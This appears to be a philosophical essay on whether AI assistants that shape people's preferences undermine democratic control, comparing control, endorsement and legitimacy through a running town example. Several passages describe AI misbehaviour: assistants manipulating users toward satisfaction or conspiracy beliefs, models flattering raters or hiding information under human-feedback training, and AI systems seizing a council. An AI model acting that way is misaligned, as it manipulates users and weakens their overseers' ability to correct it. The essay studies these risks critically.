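Even without a common owner, assistants might favour the same things. Suppose each one shifts its users' ratings of the park by an amount that varies from assistant to assistant, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If n assistants have equal numbers of users, the standard deviation of their combined effect on the town's average rating is

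5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two assistants' leanings. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation | 2 assistants | 10 assistants | 100 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred assistants would typically move the town about as much as two unrelated ones, so adding more assistants helps little if they are alike.

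Models can become alike by learning from text about each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and this text became training data for later models. People could then get Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a few lines of prompting.

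Sydney shows that a pattern can spread between companies without anyone planning it. The case is weak evidence that assistants give similar advice, because the persona appeared in later models only when people prompted them for it. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies now usually modify their public models to prevent this. Developers can therefore remove a shared pattern once they notice it, though a mild preference for parks would be much harder to notice.

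To test whether assistants influence people's views in similar ways, researchers could randomly assign people to different assistants, let them ask about contested subjects as they normally would, and compare how their views changed. Comparing the wording of answers wouldn't settle the question, because two models could make different arguments and still move people in the same direction, or agree on every fact but emphasise different ones.

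### A culture that people no longer steer

If all assistants shared a leaning by accident, that wouldn't violate Ingham's condition, because nobody would be using the leaning to control the public. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their culture without anyone taking control of it. This is part of what they call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that could happen without any AI system seizing power.

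Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices and values as culture, along with art and media. They treat these as competing to spread, somewhat as genes do. Until now, ideas and customs have spread only when people adopted them and passed them on. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this protection was far from perfect.

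AI could weaken the protection by taking over the work of creating, selecting and passing on culture. A story might then spread because AI systems can easily process and reproduce it, whether or not it benefits people. AI could also generate and test ideas faster than societies develop resistance to harmful ones. As more of social life takes place through AI, people would find it harder to opt out.

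In the milder outcome they describe, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, most culture circulates between AI systems, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it.

The argument is about incentives and history, and it doesn't measure how far this has gone. People would also keep some influence as long as they were the audience. If the residents stopped reading stories that bored them, fewer such stories would spread, even if AI wrote them all. That influence would shrink if AI systems became a large part of the audience, as Kulveit and colleagues think they might, and it would mean less if AI changed what people found boring.

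They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. The modern Western view of individual freedom, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They reply that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That may be right, but it replaces the question of what people want with the question of what is good for them, and people also answer that question using standards from their culture.

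### A loss that people might not notice

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, focuses on this difficulty. People notice when they can't find work, and voters notice when their votes stop counting. But people judge changes in their culture by standards that the culture itself forms, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo calls this kind of disempowerment "self-concealing". It is the same problem as Maya's gratitude for her feed, extended to a whole society.

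If Sahoo is right, boycotts, public consultations and elections can't be relied on to correct the problem, since they all depend on people objecting. The paper proposes that citizens' assemblies set binding rules for new kinds of AI product before companies release them. It also proposes an index of human influence over culture, which is a weighted average of four measures:

- the share of people's attention that goes to work made mainly by humans
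- the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans meaningfully oversee
- the share of social time that people spend with other people and not with AI
- the diversity of AI-generated culture compared with human culture

The index would detect some changes that nobody complains about, but it measures how much humans take part in culture, not whether their wants are independent. A country where human officials wrote all the propaganda and censored everything else would score perfectly on the first two measures, and its citizens could score perfectly on the third by talking only to each other. Sahoo acknowledges that the score on the fourth measure could rise if AI made human culture less diverse, because AI-generated culture would look more diverse by comparison.

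The claim of self-concealment is also hard to test. If complaints are taken as evidence that AI is harming a culture, and silence as evidence that the harm is hidden, then nothing people say could count against the claim. Sahoo argues for the claim but doesn't measure the effect. Sahoo does say that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the works cited for this are from 2014, and later experiments on feeds found much smaller effects.

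A culture also contains many standards, which are unlikely to all change at once. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it afterwards, so they still had a standard by which to object. Grandparents, religious communities and people who avoid AI would probably keep other standards. A change seems more likely to go unnoticed if it is slow and affects nearly everyone, because each generation then has fewer people to compare itself with.

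### Whether people would push back

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without much opposition. He thinks these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

He first argues that people respond to their interpretation of events. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widespread belief that AI was manipulating people could likewise lead them to resist it, even if no one had felt manipulated. Beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike over issues that included AI.

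Countries also regulate AI differently. The European Union has stricter laws on AI, China has binding rules on content, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to affect countries in different ways and at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. These differences could also help with the problem of concealment, because people could compare themselves with a society that had adopted AI differently. The comparison would be rough, since countries differ in many other ways and may use similar models.

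The last main source of resistance Jedlička describes is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. People might rebel against an AI carer that kept telling them what to do. But he recognises that others may grow attached to AI and defend it, and he imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but they are less convincing as an answer to Sahoo, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss. The machine-breakers were protesting about their livelihoods, and the machines hadn't changed their wish to earn a living. Reactance also requires people to notice a threat, and most participants in the experiment that reordered X feeds noticed nothing. Interpretation is a more promising answer, since a warning can reach people who haven't noticed anything. But if they ask an assistant whether to believe the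 warning, the assistant's answer affects how they interpret it.

Protests about jobs could still slow cultural change by limiting how much people use AI. But Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that governments might suppress it.

### Representatives who help form preferences

Some theorists of democracy doubt that a public's wants ever exist before politics. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) discusses a dilemma for researchers, who expect democratic governments to respond to what citizens want but find that what citizens want depends on the context. Disch attributes the dilemma to the researchers' expectations, not to a failure of mass democracy. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes the broader view behind this, that being represented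 helps shape people's identities, interests and preferences.

In the town, for example, some tenants might be unhappy about damp, others about rents and others about a particular landlord. A councillor who campaigns on behalf of "the renters" could give them a common cause and a demand for flats that none of them had made before. She would change what they want, but she might also give them more power. As Ingham points out, even Schumpeter allowed that a group's will can lie dormant for decades until a leader turns it into a political force.

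In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. If voters had complete control, a representative would be only a delegate, doing what the voters would have done.

*Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) raises a similar objection to the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view. Kolodny holds that citizens avoid being subordinate to officials if they have equal opportunities for informed, autonomous influence over how officials use their power. Citizens must be able to direct what officials do, as well as choose and remove them. Bistagnino worries that this leaves too little room for representatives and citizens to change each other's minds. She accepts that representatives might distort what people want, but sees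 no compelling reason to rule out a more constructive relationship. This shows that such a relationship is possible, but it doesn't show that voters can count on having one.

Disch's measure of whether representation is legitimate is reflexivity, which she applies to the political system as a whole. Roughly, this means that people can question and revise what representatives claim on their behalf. It suggests a different idea of independence:

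*A public's wants are independent if they remain open to effective challenge, whoever helped to form them.*

By this standard, the renters' demand can be independent even though the councillor helped create it. Her opponents can hear what she tells people and answer it, and the renters can persuade her to change her position or vote her out. If an assistant talks privately with each resident, opponents can hear and answer much less of what it says. Residents can complain to it, but they may have no way to change its makers' aims. Competition between assistants would help only if people heard from more than one, or if rivals could see and dispute what each assistant was saying.

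This standard is easier to apply than comparing people with what they would have wanted without AI, because it doesn't require a society that AI has never influenced. Each year, the town could choose 50 residents at random and have someone independent of the assistant's makers give each of them a strong, unfamiliar argument against their current view. If 30 changed their minds in the first year but only 4 did after five years with the assistant, that would be a warning sign even if nobody had complained. A similar fall among residents who didn't use the assistant would suggest that something else was the cause, or that the assistant had influenced them through their neighbours.

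The test could make easily swayed people look open-minded. If the widower agreed with whoever had spoken to him last, he would change his mind after every challenge. So the town would also need to give people some bad arguments and check that they rejected them.

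## Endorsement and legitimacy as replacements for control

If residents can control what the council builds while an assistant controls what they want, control may be the wrong standard for a successful transition to advanced AI. The standard could instead be endorsement, meaning that the transition goes well if people approve of the result, whoever brought it about. Another option is legitimacy, meaning that the transition goes well if the powers and processes behind the result were rightful.

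Endorsement and legitimacy both have some appeal as replacements for control. People can control an outcome and still hate it, as when a town's residents vote for a fountain and then can't bear the noise. They can also be glad of things they never controlled, such as the discovery of penicillin.

### Approval now and approval afterwards

The simplest version of endorsement counts present approval. The town could ask residents whether they are pleased with the park on the day it opens. But an assistant that made them want the park will usually have made them pleased with it too, so this version has the same gap as Ingham's definition of control. It is also weaker in one way, because a council that would have built the park however people voted could still get excellent approval ratings, even though it fails Ingham's test.

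Retrospective approval seems better because people often refine their views with experience. Someone who hated piano lessons as a child may be glad of them at thirty. To show what can go wrong, Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who asked her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It would then ignore her original wishes and support her unhealthy habits, and Alice would end up truly satisfied. The earlier Alice might have found this horrifying and called it manipulation.

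An AI that needs only later approval has more freedom than one that must satisfy people at each moment. The AI judged by Bob's moment-to-moment standards needed three steps to come out ahead by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If only his final standards count, one step is enough, because Bob the conspiracy theorist scores that step at 100, while he would have scored it at 10 if the AI had left him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since raters judge answers after reading them. A model can then do well by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

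We could also ask the earlier Alice, who would have objected to the assistant's influence, though the later Alice approves of it. But Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer nudged her to exercise, also objected beforehand and approved afterwards, and many people would let the trainer carry on. If only the earlier self's approval counts, Diana doesn't exercise, and Derek becomes a poet and is miserable. If both selves must approve, an AI can hardly do anything. To treat Alice and Diana differently, we need a reason beyond approval to trust one version of a person over another.

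### Approval on reflection

Reflective endorsement is what people would approve of if they thought carefully and knew the relevant facts. This standard helps if the assistant soothed Alice with false reassurance, because she might object once she learned the truth about her health. But if she knows the risks and no longer minds them, reflection may not change her mind. Frankfurt's test of whether a desire is a person's own had the same weakness.

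*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, considers a similar proposal, that AI should follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. This would avoid many errors, but designers would have to correct the preferences they observe, so someone must decide what counts as a correction. Following David Hume, Gabriel also argues that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others. For example, a town could reflect at length and still endorse driving out a minority.

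Approval can also reflect adaptive preferences. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily.

### Idealised approval

A more ambitious version relies on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed than they will ever be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to our own ideals and had developed together for longer.

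Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

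Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so combining different people's volitions isn't a simple majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Our distant future selves could therefore warn us off a mistake more easily than direct us towards a goal we don't understand.

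This proposal handles Alice's case better than the simpler ones because her contentment doesn't settle the question. But the extrapolation has to start from Alice at a particular time. The earlier Alice wished to be someone who ate well, so her ideal self would probably refuse the fast food. The later Alice may wish to be someone who doesn't worry about food, and her ideal self might order it. The proposal also considers how people wish to be extrapolated, but an assistant could influence that wish too.

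Yudkowsky wants to include the effects people have on each other as they develop, because nobody's values develop in isolation. This raises another difficulty, because a designer would have to decide whether this imagined social life includes AI assistants. If it does, the assistants' leanings affect the result. If it doesn't, the designer needs to know how people would have developed without AI, the baseline that proved so hard to estimate.

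A person may also have no single ideal self. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and accepts that Fred would probably write different AIs in different possible futures. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract mathematical question. Carlsmith has raised a similar doubt about idealised values in general. Several ways of idealising a person can seem reasonable and still lead to different values. She has to choose between them using the values she already has, so an AI that has shaped those values has also shaped her choice.

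Carroll and colleagues add that the person may never be able to reach the ideal state. Even advice based on the right ideal could be bad if serving that ideal changed the person for the worse, as pursuing Derek's ambition did.

Yudkowsky recognises a moral hazard in extrapolating people's wishes. In everyday life, he thinks, people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they guess badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should stand. He thinks AI calls for different precautions, but the problem remains. An ideal close to the actual person will keep whatever changes an AI has made to her, while a more distant one might not. But she may be unable to recognise the distant ideal as hers or check that anyone has worked it out correctly.

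So no version of endorsement restrains an influential AI unless the judge has standards that the AI didn't produce. Endorsement therefore needs an account of independence from the AI as much as control does.

### Acceptance that power has produced

Legitimacy might avoid this problem because a power can be illegitimate even if everyone accepts it. *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), starts from what he calls the first political question: how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state uses power to secure these, but that power mustn't become part of the danger it is meant to prevent. To be legitimate, the state must therefore justify its power to each person under its authority by something more than its ability to coerce them.

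His example of power without such a justification is ancient Sparta. The Spartans openly regarded the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and at one time Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. So a Helot revolt was simply an attempt to fight back. A state that tells people it would be wrong to fight back claims more than the power to force them, so it owes them a justification.

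People may accept a justification because it is good, or because those in power have trained them to accept it. Williams therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle:

*Acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance.*

The principle removes one argument in the power's favour, but it doesn't make the power illegitimate. If the town's assistant had produced residents' contentment, its makers couldn't use that contentment to defend its role, but they could still show that its advice was accurate or that residents could easily leave.

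As written, the principle covers coercive power, and the assistant doesn't coerce anyone. Extending it to persuasion seems natural, since people's contentment is poor evidence that a power is legitimate if that power could have made them content with anything. But every successful argument produces acceptance. If the council honestly explains a new tax and convinces residents, it would be absurd to ignore their agreement because the council produced it. Williams says the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

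Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes a counterfactual version of the test, in which the question is whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they hadn't been subject to force. For the town, the question would be whether residents would accept the assistant's role if it had never influenced them, which again requires a baseline. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is also in tension with Williams's wish to derive political standards from practices inherent in political life. This may be because rulers have always worked to produce acceptance, so a rule that discounts such acceptance may need support from outside politics.

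Williams thinks liberals defend free speech first of all because citizens need to know whether the state is meeting its obligation to justify itself. Residents would similarly need to learn about the assistant from someone other than the assistant.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect such changes. An AI can therefore go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one, as a chatbot would if it held Charlie to his old, unhealthy patterns of thinking.

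On this account, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he can hear it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The first change seems legitimate and the second doesn't, although both people end up with the same taste. The third person's recommender keeps serving jazz videos until they become obsessed, and that case falls somewhere in between.

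Ammann provisionally explains a legitimate change as one that is largely self-determined and that the person can slow, stop or redirect. Ruth's change of mind about the park easily qualifies. Maya's is more like the case of the jazz videos. The widower could close the app whenever he liked, but he would lose most of his companionship.

This criterion distinguishes Alice's case from Diana's, which approval alone could not do. Alice never chose to have an assistant work on her worries until she was easier to satisfy, and she had little chance to stop a process she didn't know about. The nudges Diana received could be legitimate if she had signed up for them and could turn them off.

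Alice's original request is harder to judge. She freely asked the assistant to refuse her later requests, so she used her self-determination to give up some of her ability to change course. The assistant can respect that choice by continuing to refuse, or let her revise it by ordering the fast food, but it can't do both. Ammann's criterion doesn't settle which matters more.

The criterion also brings back a kind of control, because meeting it depends on whether people control how their values change, though no longer on whether they control what the council builds.

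### Fair process instead of true values

Legitimacy can also apply to the choice of values that AI systems follow. Gabriel argues against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. He thinks no current theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality. Even someone who had found the right theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagreed, which could lead to domination. He concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different values would regard as fair.

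He considers three ways to find such principles. People may already agree on some for different reasons, as many do on human rights. They might choose principles behind the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society. Or they could vote, which adds legitimacy because people have actively endorsed the result.

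An AI that shapes values threatens these methods to different degrees. The more it has influenced the people who agree on principles, the less independent their agreement is. Gabriel, following Rawls, wants people to keep affirming the principles after seeing them in practice. This is normally a demanding test, but an AI that could win people over to whatever it did would always pass it, and could win a vote in the same way.

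The veil of ignorance does better, because a resident who doesn't know whether she prefers parks can't favour them, wherever her preference came from. But nobody chooses from behind the veil, so theorists have to work out what people there would choose. Gabriel tentatively suggests that these people might want opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own autonomy. If he is right, human control would be one of the principles a fair process produces, rather than something the process replaces.

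He also wants the process to cope with widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be making similar mistakes. This is a reason not to protect people from AI influence by freezing their present values, which might include an error they would otherwise have corrected.

### Pettit and the problem of an acceptable direction

For Pettit, a state is legitimate to the extent that its people control how it imposes order on them. On this view, legitimacy can't replace control, because we have to know whether people are in control before we can call the state legitimate.

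Other accounts avoid this circle. Williams thinks that some non-liberal states have been legitimate, and his basic demand for justification doesn't mention popular control. But that demand requires a justification acceptable to each person, so he has to distinguish real acceptance from acceptance that power has produced.

Pettit's account also has a problem with acceptance. He requires people to push the state in a direction that they find acceptable, or at least one that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others finds acceptable. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, points out that Pettit means what people actually accept, not what they ought to accept. A hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker seem unlikely to always accept the same direction.

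According to Ingham, Pettit switches to a weaker requirement when he describes how a democracy could work. Public debate gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may choose only policies that comply with them. But a policy can comply with every shared norm and still be unacceptable to everyone, because each citizen holds some other, unshared norm that it violates.

Ingham represents each norm as the set of options it permits, and uses this to show that changes in citizens' views can have perverse effects. His example can be adapted to the town. Suppose there are two residents, and the council would most like to build the flats, then the park, then the mixed plan. The residents' norms are:

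- a height limit, which permits the park and the mixed plan
- a demand for both homes and open space, which permits only the mixed plan
- a demand for the lowest cost, which permits only the park

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First resident's norms | Height limit | Height limit |
| Second resident's norms | Height limit; homes and open space | Lowest cost |
| Norms they share | Height limit | None |
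| What the council builds | Park | Flats |

At first, the shared height limit rules out the flats, so the council chooses the park. The second resident objects because the park has no homes. She then comes to accept only the cheapest plan, which is the park. But the same change means she no longer cares about height, so the limit is no longer a shared norm and the council builds the flats, which she now finds unacceptable.

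To prevent this, Ingham considers a rule that the government may switch from one option to another only if some citizen has gained a reason to choose the new option over the old, or lost a reason to choose the old over the new. Here, having a reason to choose one option over another means accepting a norm that permits the first and forbids the second. Ingham proves that if there are at least three options, a government can follow this rule and respect all shared norms only if it always obeys the norms of one particular citizen, whatever everyone else thinks. He takes this as a reason to doubt the rule rather than to reject Pettit's account.

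The example also suggests another way for an assistant to influence the council. A norm stops being universal as soon as one person gives it up, so in this model an assistant could free the council to build the flats by talking one resident out of the height limit, without persuading anyone to want the flats. Real political norms are more durable, but weakening one may still be easier than winning support for a plan.

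### Rules in law and company documents

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examined the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That draft banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applied only if the system distorted people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The final law, whose ban has applied since February 2025, made only small changes to the wording.

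Franklin and colleagues object that the ban covers behaviour but not preferences. A system could distort someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later, when it would be harder to apply the ban. They recommend adding a ban on systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

The town shows both the value and the limits of this proposal. If the assistant gradually makes residents care less about rents, their behaviour eventually changes when they vote for the park, but a regulator would have to trace that vote back to a year of conversations. The proposed ban would let the regulator act before the vote. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant had distorted preferences rather than just changed them, and a ban on purposeful distortion wouldn't cover accidental distortion. Franklin and colleagues also propose that a person's decision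 is informed only if she understands how AI has influenced her. Maya's vote wouldn't meet that condition, even if every photograph in her feed was genuine.

AI companies' own rules rely more on openness and endorsement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis.

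A model that followed these rules wouldn't wait until the widower was tired and lonely to argue for the park. But it can't disclose a leaning it hasn't detected, and training can bias a model without giving it an agenda. The test of what people would endorse on reflection has all the difficulties of reflective endorsement, and it leaves the judgement partly to the model whose influence is in question.

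### Four cases compared

Control, endorsement and legitimacy give different verdicts on four cases:

- **Open takeover.** AI systems seize the council and build a data centre on the site, while residents protest.
- **Benevolent total persuasion.** An assistant could make residents want any plan, but it only ever leads them to want plans that are good for them. The council does what they want.
- **Slow drift.** Over thirty years, many assistants with the same accidental leaning make the town fonder of parks. Nobody intends this, and hardly anyone notices.
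- **Reasoned change of mind.** Ruth hears a true argument, checks it, thinks for a week and changes her vote.

The table uses Ingham's definition of control and applies it to what the council builds. Endorsement means people's actual approval, and legitimacy depends on the process and on who holds power.

| Case | Control | Endorsement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open takeover | Lost | Absent, unless the AI wins people over later | Absent |
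| Benevolent total persuasion | Kept | Present | Absent if people can't resist or redirect the persuasion |
| Slow drift | Kept | Present | Unclear |
| Reasoned change of mind | Kept | Present | Present |

Control and actual approval can't distinguish Ruth from someone the assistant could have persuaded of anything. Idealised endorsement may not either, because if the assistant leads residents only to good plans, their wiser selves might approve of every one. The remaining objection is to the assistant's power, which it could have used differently, and only legitimacy addresses that power directly.

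Slow drift is harder to judge because nobody has seized or misused power. By Ammann's criterion, its legitimacy depends on whether people could have changed course. They may have been free to do so throughout but never tried, because the drift also changed the standards by which they would have objected. The town could get some evidence by telling residents about the drift and giving them a practical way to reverse it. If they kept their new tastes after hearing from people who didn't share them, the change would look more legitimate, but it still might not be.

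Relying on endorsement alone is dangerous because an open takeover would count as a success if the AI systems won people over after seizing the council. Under the critical theory principle, extended to persuasion, that later approval would not justify the takeover.

But a legitimate process can also lead to a loss of control. Suppose the residents vote, after a fair and well-informed debate, to give an AI system permanent power over planning. The decision might be legitimate when they make it, and they might be happy with the results. But if their grandchildren later want flats and the system won't build them, the grandchildren have no control over the site, even though the vote was fair.
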